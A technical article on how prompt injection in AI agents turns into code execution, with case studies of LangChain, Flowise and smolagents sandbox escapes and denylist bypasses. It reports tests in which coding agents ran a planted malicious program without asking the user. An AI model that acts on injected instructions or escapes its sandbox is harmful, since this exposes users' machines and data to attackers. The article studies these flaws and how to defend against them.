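# Prompt injection and code injection in self-modifying AI agents: sandboxing eval and dynamic imports

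## How text becomes running code in an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and then carries them out. It may search the web, edit files, send messages or run commands, and it can take many steps without waiting for a person at each one. Many agents write and run code, since a short program is often the quickest way to an answer. Some also change themselves by saving new tools for later use, editing their own settings, or rewriting their own source code.

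Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Code injection, which is decades older, gets a program to execute an attacker's code by placing it where the program expects data. An agent that runs code written by its model combines the two, so a sentence in a document can lead the agent to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. This is remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine they do not control. If the agent can also modify itself, the attacker's code may remain after the user deletes the document.

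### The agent loop

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into planning and reasoning, a memory, a set of tools, and channels to the user and the outside world. The language model does the planning, but it only produces text, so it cannot open a file or add up a column itself. An ordinary program around it, called a harness, does those things in a loop. The harness assembles a context, the full text that the model will read, from the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model continues that text by either answering the user or naming an action to take. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

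Suppose an office manager asks an agent to summarise a spreadsheet of travel costs. The model first outputs a request to open the file, and the harness opens it and pastes the cells into the context. The model then writes a short calculation to total the costs, the harness runs it and pastes in the total, and the model writes the summary. Now suppose an outside supplier filled in one of the rows, and that row's comment cell contains a sentence addressed to the model instead of a remark about a hotel bill. To keep the example harmless, suppose the attacker only wants the manager's computer to print the word "hello".

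By the time the model reads that cell, the manager's request and the supplier's sentence are part of the same text. David C traces the problem to this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. The problem looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can make injection harder by marking the spreadsheet's cells as data or training the model to prioritise its instructions, but David C thinks there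 is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

### Injection through data

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without access to the system plants text in data the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code package. The supplier's comment cell is an indirect injection, and the manager is the victim.

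Greshake and colleagues tested their injections on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on GPT-4 applications they built with mock tools for search, email and memory. Bing Chat's filters stopped certain instructions when a user typed them, but not when they arrived inside a web page. In most cases the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the session. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attacks without reporting success rates, and their attack on GitHub's code-completion tool Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs. Their lasting contribution was the concept that retrieved prompts can act as "arbitrary code", which they meant partly as an analogy, with the model as the computer and English as the programming language.

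Prompt injection can become code injection when the harness passes the model's output to an interpreter, the program that executes code. According to MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, the consequences depend entirely on what the model's output connects to. The result might be an embarrassing sentence from a chatbot, or remote code execution by an attacker if the output goes to a code interpreter. The entry includes the real case of a library that used a language model to write database queries and then to chart the results. An injected prompt could replace the charting code with arbitrary Python.

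MITRE rates the effectiveness of cleaning the input as high, a more hopeful view than David C's. The difference comes largely from MITRE's example, in which a chatbot compares two catalogue entries and an attacker adds a sentence after one of the entry numbers. Checking that each input looks like an entry number solves that problem completely. The same kind of check wouldn't work for a comment cell in a spreadsheet, or for most of what people want agents to read, because that text has no fixed form.

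### Where the code comes in

Code injection can happen without a language model. MITRE's catalogue entry for it, *CWE-94*, covers any product that builds code from outside input without neutralising the parts that could change what the code does. One of its examples is a short Python program that asks the user for a list of numbers and adds them up. The programmer uses `eval`, a function that runs a string as code, to turn text such as "3, 5, 8" into a list. But `eval` will also run any other expression the user types, including one that deletes files. The fix is to split the text at the commas and convert each piece to an integer, so that anything other than a number produces an error.

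That repair works because the program never needed code. An agent that calculates by writing Python would lose that feature if its developers stripped the code out of the model's output, so they have to decide what the code may do and what it can reach if it does something else. Most of the defences in the published cases address those two questions.

Text can reach an interpreter by several routes, and the spreadsheet agent could be exposed to all of them. The most direct is dynamic evaluation, in which a running program executes a string as code. To total the travel costs, the agent writes a line of Python, which the harness passes to `eval` or `exec`. Normally the line just adds numbers. If the model follows the instruction in the comment cell, the line also includes code to print "hello", and Python runs both parts.

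Another route is the dynamic import, which loads a module chosen while the program runs. A module is a file of code that other programs can use. According to *The import system* in the Python documentation, importing a module executes its code. Importing a package, a folder of modules, runs the package's initialisation file, and importing a module deep inside a package first runs the initialisation files of the packages above it. So if the comment cell leads the agent to load a module of the attacker's, "hello" can appear before the agent calls any of the module's functions. A harness that checks every function call but lets imports through would make its first check after the attacker's code had already run.

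Injected text can also run later, through a settings file. Many agents read such a file when they start, and it may list servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools. The agent launches the programs on the list. If it can also write to the file, the text in the comment cell can lead it to add an entry. Nothing odd happens during the summary, but "hello" appears the next time the manager opens the agent. The coding assistants Copilot and Kiro could both edit their own settings this way.

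An agent may also keep a skill library, a persistent store of executable tools that it retrieves, reuses and adds to. Suppose the spreadsheet agent writes a good routine for summarising travel costs and saves it for next quarter. If the routine contains the extra line, next quarter's summary will also print "hello", even though the new spreadsheet is harmless. Anyone who investigates that later session will find a normal request and a tool that the agent wrote itself. EvoMAL, a research attack, works through an agent's own tools in this way.

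### What self-modification adds

A self-modifying agent is one that changes what it will do later by writing its own tools, settings, instructions or source code. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, study a narrower class: agents that change themselves in response to experience, with the aim of doing better in future, and whose changes last. A coding assistant that edits its settings because a web page told it to is self-modifying without being self-evolving in this sense. The survey's notation is useful for both, because it makes plain where an injection gets in. It represents an agent system as

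Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ})

where Γ is the architecture that controls the order of work, the ψᵢ are the language models, the Cᵢ are their contexts (prompts and memory) and the Wᵢ are the tools. After a task, a self-evolving strategy f produces the next version of the agent:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Here τ is the trajectory, the sequence of everything the agent observed and did, and r is the feedback it received. The supplier's comment cell is one of the observations in τ, so text that an attacker wrote is an input to the function that builds the next agent, Π′. That agent is the starting point for the following version.

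Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a simple form of this in 2023. They gave their GPT-4 application a store for notes, and an injection led the model to save part of the injected text there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read its last conversation from memory. The injection then took effect again, and the model answered in a pirate accent. The stored text still had to influence the model a second time. Stored code is worse in this respect because a saved tool or startup entry runs without that step.

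Saving text also changes how the agent treats it. While the attacker's sentence is in the spreadsheet, a careful harness can handle it as untrusted input. Once the agent has turned it into a tool or a standing instruction, it is stored with the agent's own files. Unless the harness recorded where it came from, later runs cannot tell it from the agent's own work and will rely on it as if it were. There is some evidence that present agents trust such files more. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that tested two coding agents in 2026, noted that both treat instruction files, which hold standing directions for a project, differently from other files. The agents appeared to be more lenient towards instruction files even when these came with a stranger's code.

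### Filters and sandboxes

If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore the comment cell, the remaining protection has to come from outside the model. David C recommends safeguards that constrain what the system can do and do not depend on a language model. For an agent that runs code, these are broadly filters, which inspect code before it runs, and sandboxes, which limit what the code can do while it runs.

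A filter could search the code for suspicious words, but the same program can be written in many ways. It works better if it checks the abstract syntax tree (AST), the structured form into which source code is parsed. Python builds this tree before running a program, and the Python documentation's *ast* page describes how other programs can obtain and examine it. The expression `120 + 80 * 2` becomes an addition whose left branch is 120 and whose right branch is a multiplication of 80 by 2. A filter for the travel-cost agent could visit each node of the tree and refuse to run anything that contains, say, an import, regardless of the code's spacing and layout. However, the tree only shows how the code is written, so it may be impossible to tell from it what a name will refer to when the program runs.

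The filter can use a denylist, which blocks named items and permits the rest, or an allowlist, which permits only named items. MITRE advises against relying on denylists alone, because whoever writes one is likely to miss at least one dangerous item, especially as the surrounding software changes. It still considers them useful for spotting attacks. David C makes the same complaint about filters that look for known attack phrases in a prompt, since there are endless ways to rephrase a sentence. An allowlist is safer because it blocks anything its author forgot to include. For example, if the agent's calculator accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs, it won't run a dangerous function that its author overlooked.

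A calculator with that allowlist is less useful because it cannot read a date, draw a chart or open a second file. Each item that a developer adds to make the agent more helpful is also something an attacker can try to misuse. Even very narrow tools can be vulnerable. Python's `literal_eval` reads plain values such as numbers and lists and is meant to avoid executing code, but deeply nested input can still exhaust the computer's memory. MITRE notes that Python's documentation discourages its use on untrusted data.

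A language-level sandbox restricts a program from inside the same process and language runtime. For example, it might give the model's code a few permitted functions and hide everything else. This is fast, uses few resources, and lets the agent pass values back and forth easily. But the restricted code and the harness share one memory and one set of objects, so the restriction holds only if the sandbox's developer has blocked every path from the permitted objects to the forbidden ones. *The Python Programming Language*, a security guide from the Linux distribution Fedora, warns that sandboxing untrusted Python code "does not work reliably" and that the standard version of Python is unsuitable for it. JavaScript has a stronger option, the isolate, which is a separate instance of the engine with its own memory. It shares no objects with the host program unless the host passes them in.

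An operating-system sandbox enforces limits from outside the agent's process, so they apply however the Python code is written. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine controls which files the process can open, which programs it can start and which network addresses it can contact. If the spreadsheet agent runs in a sandbox with access to only one folder, code from the comment cell cannot read the manager's email on the same computer.

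It can still falsify the summary. MITRE points out that a sandbox of this kind reduces the damage to the operating system but leaves the rest of the application exposed. Self-modifying agents are more exposed because they must be able to write to the place where their skill library and settings are stored. If that place is inside the sandbox, injected code can change the agent's future behaviour without leaving it.

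### Coding agents that review hostile code

*Friendly Fire*, a set of tests the AI Now Institute published in July 2026, suggests that newer models are still not good enough at recognising planted instructions for the problem to matter less. In the tests, a user asked a coding agent to check an outside software library for security problems, a use that AI companies advertise. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5. Both ran in modes where an automatic classifier handles most approvals, so the agent can run commands the classifier considers safe without asking the user to confirm each one.

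The researchers added misleading text and a malicious program to a copy of an ordinary open-source library. They then asked each agent, in one short sentence, to perform security testing on it. The agents read the planted material, treated the program as part of the testing and ran it without asking the user, which is remote code execution.

The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognized that the added files were not part of the original library but still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library's code contained any prompt injection attempts, neither model found them. Models have become better at catching crude attacks, though. When the maintainer of another project added a blunt instruction for AI agents to delete code, Claude Code detected it and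 stopped.

AI Now Institute researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they gave no success rate. They stopped once they had a program running and did not try to break out of a sandbox. They based their claim that sandboxes are insufficient on other people's findings, including two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox that have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities. They told both companies about the attack, although it fell outside both companies' disclosure policies. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reported that neither company had answered its request for comment.

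AI Now concludes that changes to the model cannot fix the problem, and recommends that nobody let an agent read untrusted data while it can execute arbitrary code. Taken literally, that would rule out the spreadsheet agent and most coding agents. Security specialists interviewed by ITPro disagreed about how far to go. Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security thought that an attack which works unchanged across two vendors reveals "a structural property of how these agents work", while Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI did not think it should rule out using AI for defence. The transfer between vendors favours Eliyahu's reading, and more cases followed within weeks. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. All three companies released mitigations, and Google changed which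 material Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended.

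## LangChain and Flowise: running the code a model returns

Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, so developers began asking them to write Python programs that do the calculation. LangChain, an open-source framework for building applications around language models, included a component for this called `LLMMathChain`, which had the model turn a question into code and then ran the code with `exec`. Because `exec` runs any Python code, whoever wrote the question could try to make the model return code that did something other than arithmetic. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in a database of vulnerable software packages, records that prompt injection could execute arbitrary code this way in LangChain versions up to 0.0.131.

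The vulnerability database Safety lists version 0.0.142 as containing the fix. The maths chain replaced `exec` with `evaluate`, a function from numexpr, a library for calculating numerical expressions. But `evaluate` could also run arbitrary code, so it was not the narrow calculator that an allowlist calls for. CIRCL's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023), published that September, lists LangChain 0.0.245 as vulnerable through this function. The numexpr developers fixed it in version 2.8.5, and the record lists 0.0.308 as the patched release of LangChain. Numexpr is an optional dependency of LangChain.

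### How common the flaw was

In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for the maths chain's flaw in 11 frameworks. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from the functions that can execute code, such as `exec` and `eval`, and searches backwards through a framework's source for whatever calls them, repeating this for each caller until it reaches a function that an application developer would use. The result is a call chain, a possible path from a user's question to running code. Working backwards keeps the search small. LLMSmith took under five seconds on LangChain, while PyCG, a general tool for mapping Python programs, ran for more than 24 hours without producing a result.

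LLMSmith does not trace how data moves along a chain, so the researchers checked each chain by hand. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 51 chains. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen have CVE numbers, and six of those score 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. LangChain had five vulnerabilities, in a later version than the one that fixed the maths chain. One was in its agent for answering questions about CSV files, which ran the model's code without checking it.

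Some frameworks had defences. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables, had a language-level sandbox that restricted keywords and functions, but the researchers escaped it using Python's own features. LlamaIndex fixed a flaw they had reported, and they bypassed the fix through a third-party library. Auto-GPT held up better because it ran the model's code in a container, and the study lists no new vulnerability for it. But other researchers had already found that code inside the container could escape by overwriting the container's configuration file.

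The team then tested 51 public web applications that they suspected of using the vulnerable components. They first checked whether each application ran code, since a model can invent convincing output for a program that never ran. In one test, they asked for the hash of a random string, which a model cannot work out unaided. Twenty applications passed, and 16 allowed remote code execution. In 14 of those, the researchers could take full control of the server. Another application allowed SQL injection.

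The overall success rate, 17 out of 51, is hard to interpret because 13 of the applications where the attacks failed were broken and 10 could not run code. Among the 20 that appeared to run code, the attacks achieved remote code execution in four out of five. Neither figure estimates how common the flaw was across the market, because the researchers had picked applications that looked vulnerable.

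Liu and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do next, using a copy of one application on their own machine. They rewrote its main source file so that it gave later users false answers or leaked those users' secret keys for paid model access. Nobody had designed the application to modify itself, but the model's code ran with permission to write to the application's files, so the change outlasted the conversation that caused it.

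Two applications ran the model's code without letting attacks reach the server. They sent the code to the user's browser and ran it there in Pyodide, a build of the standard Python interpreter for WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that can run inside a JavaScript environment, such as a browser. Flowise later used Pyodide too, but ran it on the server.

### Flowise's CSV Agent

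Flowise is an open-source tool for building model workflows by dragging components called nodes onto a canvas and connecting them. Its CSV Agent node does much the same job as LangChain's CSV agent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) explains how the Flowise node worked in version 3.0.13. When it received a question, the node read the table, started Pyodide and ran a short script to extract the column names and data types. It put these into a prompt with the question and told the model to reply only with Python code. Then it ran the reply in Pyodide.

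The node had two safeguards against running harmful code. The first was a list in the prompt of operations the model must not use, with a warning that a validator would reject them. The model could disregard this instruction, which was in the same prompt as the attacker's question. The second was the validator, a denylist of regular expressions (patterns for searching text). If any pattern matched the model's code, the node did not run it.

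Neither safeguard was sufficient. Without logging in to Flowise, anyone who could send questions to a workflow containing the node could try to make the model return code that the patterns missed. That code ran with the Flowise server's privileges. GitLab gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and attributes it to the lack of proper sandboxing and an incomplete denylist. The problem would have remained even if the model never obeyed an injected instruction, because a logged-in user could configure the workflow to take its "model" replies from their own server.

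Dre Cura and Nicholas Zubrisky of TrendAI Research found the flaw. Their report reached Flowise on 26 February 2026, according to *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), a notice from the Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates the disclosure of such flaws. GitLab published its entry on 21 April and listed version 3.1.0 as the fix. Two days later, Cura reported another way to exploit the CSV agent, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026).

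This was CVE-2026-70477, a repeat of the earlier flaw. Cura's team tested version 3.1.1, in which the node still relied on a denylist and ran Pyodide without a sandbox. A prompt injection could again lead the model to write code that passed the validator. The earlier repair had made the attack somewhat harder, since GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) rates its complexity as high, while the entry for the earlier flaw rates it as low. Flowise fixed the new flaw in version 3.1.3, and GitLab published the entry on 4 August.

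Another setting in the same node lets a developer supply custom code for reading the CSV file. Averlon's *CVE-2026-41137* describes a code injection flaw in this setting, which Flowise also fixed in 3.1.0. Flowise had to fix the setting again in 3.1.3. By then it had a validator, but VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Code Injection via CSV Agent customReadCSV* explains that this was another fixed list of patterns, which an attacker could evade by disguising the code.

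### Why the patterns kept missing

A denylist over source text checks characters rather than what the code does when it runs, so a program can get past it by calling a blocked function under a different name. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* says that a filter on model-written Python may block one module but miss another that does the same thing, or miss a route through the internals of a permitted library, and concludes that such filters are rarely sufficient. Checking the syntax tree, as the automation tool n8n has done, only partly solves this.

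The difficulty is easier to see in terms of sets. Let H be the set of all programs that perform a forbidden operation, and D the set of programs that match at least one pattern on the denylist. The denylist is safe only if

H ⊆ D

so that every harmful program matches something. H is infinite, and nobody can list its members. Nor can a cleverer filter identify them exactly. By Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter for a full programming language must therefore either let some harmful programs through or block some harmless ones.

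Blocking harmless programs is acceptable up to a point. But if the table contains share prices and the filter rejects the word "open" because Python uses it to open files, an ordinary question about opening prices would fail. Developers who want the agent to stay useful will make the pattern more specific, which leaves more code uncovered.

For an allowlist, let A be the set of programs it permits. It is safe if

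A ∩ H = ∅

meaning that no permitted program is harmful. The developer can make A small enough to check. But a data agent is harder to restrict in this way than a calculator, because the libraries it needs are large and can do much more than analyse data.

Filters on shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system, have the same weakness. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of 11 open-source agents, found that the path from agent to shell was exploitable in ten of them. Five had filters that missed dangerous commands, and the other five had no filter or had a sandbox that users could switch off. The exception, Continue, had a filter that first broke commands into the parts the shell would see and asked the user about many that it could not resolve. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* points out that the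 attacks also needed a model that went along with the planted text and a mode that ran commands without asking.

### Code that ran before the check

Even a perfect denylist would have left the CSV Agent open to attack, because the validator examined only the code the model returned. Before calling the model, the node had already run some Python to load the table, which it built by pasting data from the uploaded file between quotation marks in a template. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69255* (2026) explains that the node did not ensure the data stayed inside the quotation marks, so a specially prepared file could add its own code to the template. Pyodide ran that code before the validator had anything to inspect.

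This was ordinary code injection and did not involve a language model. An old and reliable remedy would have been to pass the table to Python as a value instead of writing it into the source, much as a parameterised query passes a value to a database. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.3.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69264* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute about the same loading code, explains that an attacker with an account and permission to edit workflows could store a malicious file in one. Once the workflow was public, any request to it would run the attacker's code on the server, including an ordinary request from someone who had not logged in.

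### Why WebAssembly did not contain it

All of this code ran inside WebAssembly, which people often describe as a sandbox. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and cannot read or write outside it. To open a file or contact another computer, it must call functions supplied by its host, the JavaScript program that loaded it. Willison explains in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* that because Python has features such as `eval`, a developer has to put a complete interpreter inside WebAssembly and then connect it to the host functions it needs. How well the code is isolated depends on those connections.

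Pyodide gives Python code very broad access to its host through a module named `js`, which lets Python use JavaScript objects. Pyodide's *JavaScript API* documentation lists the default for this module as `globalThis`, the host's global object. In a browser, that object belongs to a web page, which the browser prevents from reading the user's files. Flowise ran Pyodide in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and kept the default. There, as INCIBE explains, the global object gives access to JavaScript's `eval` and to dynamic imports, and so to the Node.js modules that read files and start programs.

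The Python code could therefore use the host to do what it could not do itself. It did not have to break out of WebAssembly's memory, so the server could run the attacker's commands even if that protection worked perfectly. An isolate's separate memory is likewise little help if the host passes in an object that can do anything the host can. In the installation that Lutra Security describes, the commands ran with full administrator privileges inside the container that held Flowise. The container might still protect the rest of the machine, but not Flowise or its saved workflows, which were inside it.

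Blocking the obvious connection between Pyodide and its JavaScript host may not be enough to contain the code. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, Vladimir Tokarev and Saar Pearl of the security company Cyera presented escapes from Pyodide in seven other products, including n8n and the agent framework smolagents. According to Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, all seven relied on Python-level restrictions, such as blocking dangerous modules, and in each the researchers reached the JavaScript host by a route those restrictions did not cover. Four of the flaws have CVE numbers, with severity scores from 8.3 to 9.9.

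NVIDIA recommends running Pyodide in the user's browser, which avoids most of this. The code can then do only what a web page can, and it is isolated from the server and from other users. Liu and colleagues found this setup rare, and suggested that developers were unwilling to accept its drawbacks. Pyodide supports only some Python libraries, and the browser may have to download an entire interpreter before the first answer. The setup is also of little use to an agent that works unattended, because there is no user's browser to run the code.

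On a server, the host's own permissions matter more. Deno, an alternative to Node.js, can block access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator grants it, which limits what code can do if it escapes from Pyodide. Developers can also run the interpreter in a separate process or container, and n8n moved its Python code out of the main service after the Cyera findings. Maintainers of the seven products disagreed about who should provide this isolation. Some redesigned their software and others archived the affected component, but Underhill reports that some considered it the responsibility of whoever deploys the software.

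## smolagents: a Python interpreter with restrictions

LangChain's maths chain ran Python only for calculations, but in smolagents, an open-source library that Hugging Face first released in December 2024, the model writes Python for almost everything it does. Many agents choose an action by producing a short JSON record that names a tool and the values to give it. The library's `CodeAgent` instead writes Python code that can call each tool as a function.

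Suppose the spreadsheet agent needs exchange rates for six currencies. If it requests one search at a time, the model has to run again after each result. The agent can instead write a Python loop that makes all six searches and keeps only the numbers. According to *smolagents*, the project's description on PyPI, Python's package index, agents that write code need 30% fewer steps and do better on difficult benchmarks. *Secure code execution*, a Hugging Face tutorial for the library, adds that code can keep a result such as an image in a variable for later use, and that models have already seen plenty of good code in training.

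The drawback is that every action is a program, so a developer can't avoid running the model's code by leaving out the calculator, as they could in LangChain.

### Running the syntax tree

By default, smolagents runs the model's code in the same process as the agent, using Hugging Face's own interpreter, `LocalPythonExecutor`, instead of `exec`. The interpreter parses the code into a syntax tree and carries out the operations one at a time. It stops with an error if it reaches an operation that its developers have not defined. It imports only authorised modules. The initial list has 11, including `math`, `statistics` and `datetime`, and agent developers can extend it. The interpreter also caps the number of operations, so a `while` loop stops after a million iterations.

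This is a language-level sandbox, but a better one than a filter that inspects the syntax tree and then hands the code to Python. Such a filter has to work out in advance what each name will refer to, whereas `LocalPythonExecutor` has the actual value at each step. Since early 2025, when Hugging Face announced the change, it has checked the values that operations return and blocked dangerous functions and modules. Renaming a blocked function can defeat a text filter like Flowise's but not this check, because the function is the same object under either name.

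Suppose the model writes this for the travel costs, and that the last two lines are there because of the supplier's comment cell:

```python
import statistics
costs = [120, 80, 100]
print(statistics.mean(costs))
import os
print("hello")
```

The interpreter first parses the whole snippet. A syntax error anywhere would end the run here, before any line had taken effect. The tree contains five statements, and the interpreter takes them in order:

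1. It looks up `statistics` in the list of authorised imports, finds it and loads the module.
2. It builds a list from the three numbers and stores it under the name `costs`.
3. It finds the function `mean` in the module, calls it with the list and gets 100. This is an ordinary number, so it passes the check on returned values, and the interpreter adds it to the printed output.
4. It looks up `os`, a module that can work with files and start other programs. The module is not on the list, so the interpreter raises an error and does not load it.

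The fifth statement never runs, although the interpreter would have allowed it to print "hello". The average from the third statement is already in the output, because the interpreter checks the program as it runs it and cannot undo earlier steps. If a snippet sent an email before the forbidden import, the email would still go out.

The error message names the line that failed and lists the authorised imports. The agent adds this message to the model's context, and the model can try again. This helps when the model has picked the wrong module, but it helps just as much when the model is following an injected instruction.

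### What an authorised module brings with it

The interpreter steps through the model's code, but not the code of the modules it loads. When the snippet calls `mean`, standard Python runs that function with all the agent's permissions, and the interpreter can check only the result. Authorising a module therefore means trusting all the code in it.

Allowing code to import one module may also mean trusting the modules it uses. Hugging Face's tutorial gives the example of Python's `random` module, which uses `os` internally and keeps a reference to it, so code allowed to import `random` could reach `os` without importing it. The interpreter blocks this because its check on values detects `os` however the code reached it.

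Let M be the set of objects the developer has authorised and F the set of forbidden ones. An import list makes sure that

M ∩ F = ∅

but code can go on from an authorised object to its attributes, and from there to theirs. If R(M) is the set of everything it can reach in this way, including whatever the functions it calls return, the sandbox is safe only if

R(M) ∩ F = ∅

R(M) is much larger than M, and it changes whenever a library changes. The smolagents developers had to decide how much of it to admit. Safety's *Smolagents*, a copy of the project's release notes, records a debate in version 1.13.0 about what authorising a package such as `numpy` should allow. One option was to admit only the package itself and require each submodule to be listed separately. The other was to admit all its submodules except dangerous ones on a denylist. The developers considered the first option safer and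 the second "much more practical", and chose the second, which put a denylist inside the allowlist of packages.

Some authorised packages are dangerous even when used as designed. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article for the security company NCC Group, pointed out that common data analysis packages, including `pandas` and `numpy`, can read and write files. Hugging Face's own course on agents, which had more than 100,000 registered users, authorised both in an example without a warning. Williams set up an agent with the same imports and asked it to read source files and create a small harmless one, which worked, though not every time. An attacker who could do the same through an injection might overwrite the agent's own code without first escaping from the interpreter.

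The same is true of network access. *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers server-side request forgery through the interpreter. In this attack, someone makes a server send requests on their behalf, often to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. *smolagents@1.26.0*, the security company Snyk's page on the library, attributes the problem to the interpreter not filtering requests made with authorised modules. Williams advises leaving the default imports alone and writing a narrow tool for each outside service the agent needs. This gives up some of the flexibility that makes code agents attractive, but a tool that fetches exchange rates from one address is much easier to check than a general library for web requests.

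### Three CVEs

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, attackers could escape the interpreter in version 1.14.0 by using modules and functions it authorised, and so execute arbitrary code on the host. In the notation above, R(M) contained something from F that the checks had missed. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0, which piwheels' *smolagents*, a list of the library's releases, dates to 27 May 2025. NVD published its entry two months later. Other people also reported escapes, and huntr's *huggingface / smolagents*, a page on a platform that pays for vulnerability reports, lists two from 30 July 2025 alone, both marked as duplicates of earlier reports.

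The next flaw, CVE-2025-9959, involved Python's special attributes, called "dunder" attributes after the double underscores around their names. These record such things as an object's class and how that class relates to others, so code that can follow them may get from a harmless value to almost anything else in the Python process. Version 1.11.0 had already blocked access to them by default, but Natan Nehorai of the software company JFrog found that the check was incomplete. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001434277* (2025) shows the escape working with no extra imports authorised, so keeping to the default import list, as Williams had recommended, would not have stopped it.

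JFrog notes that the attack needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Hugging Face's fix, released in version 1.21.0 in August 2025, blocked calls to dunder methods. When announcing it, Hugging Face warned that the interpreter was still "not fully isolated" and recommended a remote executor for untrusted code. JFrog suggested the library's WebAssembly executor, but Hugging Face removed it in May 2026 after *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) reported an escape from it as well.

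CVE-2026-4963 reports that the dunder fix was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, published in March 2026, locates the problem in three of the interpreter's functions, each of which handles one kind of operation. This is a hazard of writing a new interpreter for an existing language. Python offers many ways to reach an attribute, and the interpreter has separate code for different operations, so the developers must apply the same check in all of them. The entry adds that an exploit is public and that Hugging Face did not respond when contacted.

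None of the databases lists a fix. Kodem's *CVE-2026-4963* gives no fixed version. Snyk's entry for code injection through `LocalPythonExecutor` covers every release from 1.21.0 onwards, including 1.26.0, the newest that piwheels lists. The entry does not name a CVE, so it may describe a different escape. Snyk's page is also not conclusive about fixes, because it lists as unfixed a flaw in the remote executors that Hugging Face addressed in 1.25.0. Still, there is no public evidence that the problem has been fixed, so developers should assume that code written to escape the interpreter can do so.

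### Why the severity scores differ

Severity scores for the same flaw can differ widely between records, so how urgent it appears depends on which record a reader consults. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates that flaw at 7.6 out of 10, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates it at 9.9. The scores for CVE-2026-4963 vary even more. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) gives it the maximum of 10 under version 3 of the scale and 5.3 under version 4, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) gives it 6.3 and 2.1, respectively. Only CVE-2025-9959 has a consistent score, with OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) matching JFrog's.

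| Flaw | Fixed in | Version 3 scores | Version 4 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | 1.17.0 | 7.6 and 9.9 (OSV) | none listed |
| CVE-2025-9959 | 1.21.0 | 7.6 (OSV, JFrog) | none listed |
| CVE-2026-4963 | no fix listed | 10 (Tenable), 6.3 (INCIBE) | 5.3 (Tenable, NVD), 2.1 (INCIBE) |

The two ratings of CVE-2025-5120 differ in only two assumptions. The lower rating assumes that the attack requires a user to do something and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component. The higher rating assumes neither. Whether a user has to act depends on how the agent is used. If the office manager asks for a summary and the attack is in the spreadsheet, the manager has triggered it with a routine request, but an agent that works through an inbox overnight needs no user at all. An escape by definition reaches beyond the interpreter, which favours the higher score. How much it reaches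 depends on the machine, which a score for the library cannot take into account.

### From "a first layer" to "not a security sandbox"

Hugging Face never claimed that the interpreter was escape-proof. The earliest version of its tutorial described the interpreter as "designed for security" but "not watertight". By early 2025, the tutorial called it "a first layer of security" and added that no local Python sandbox could really be watertight.

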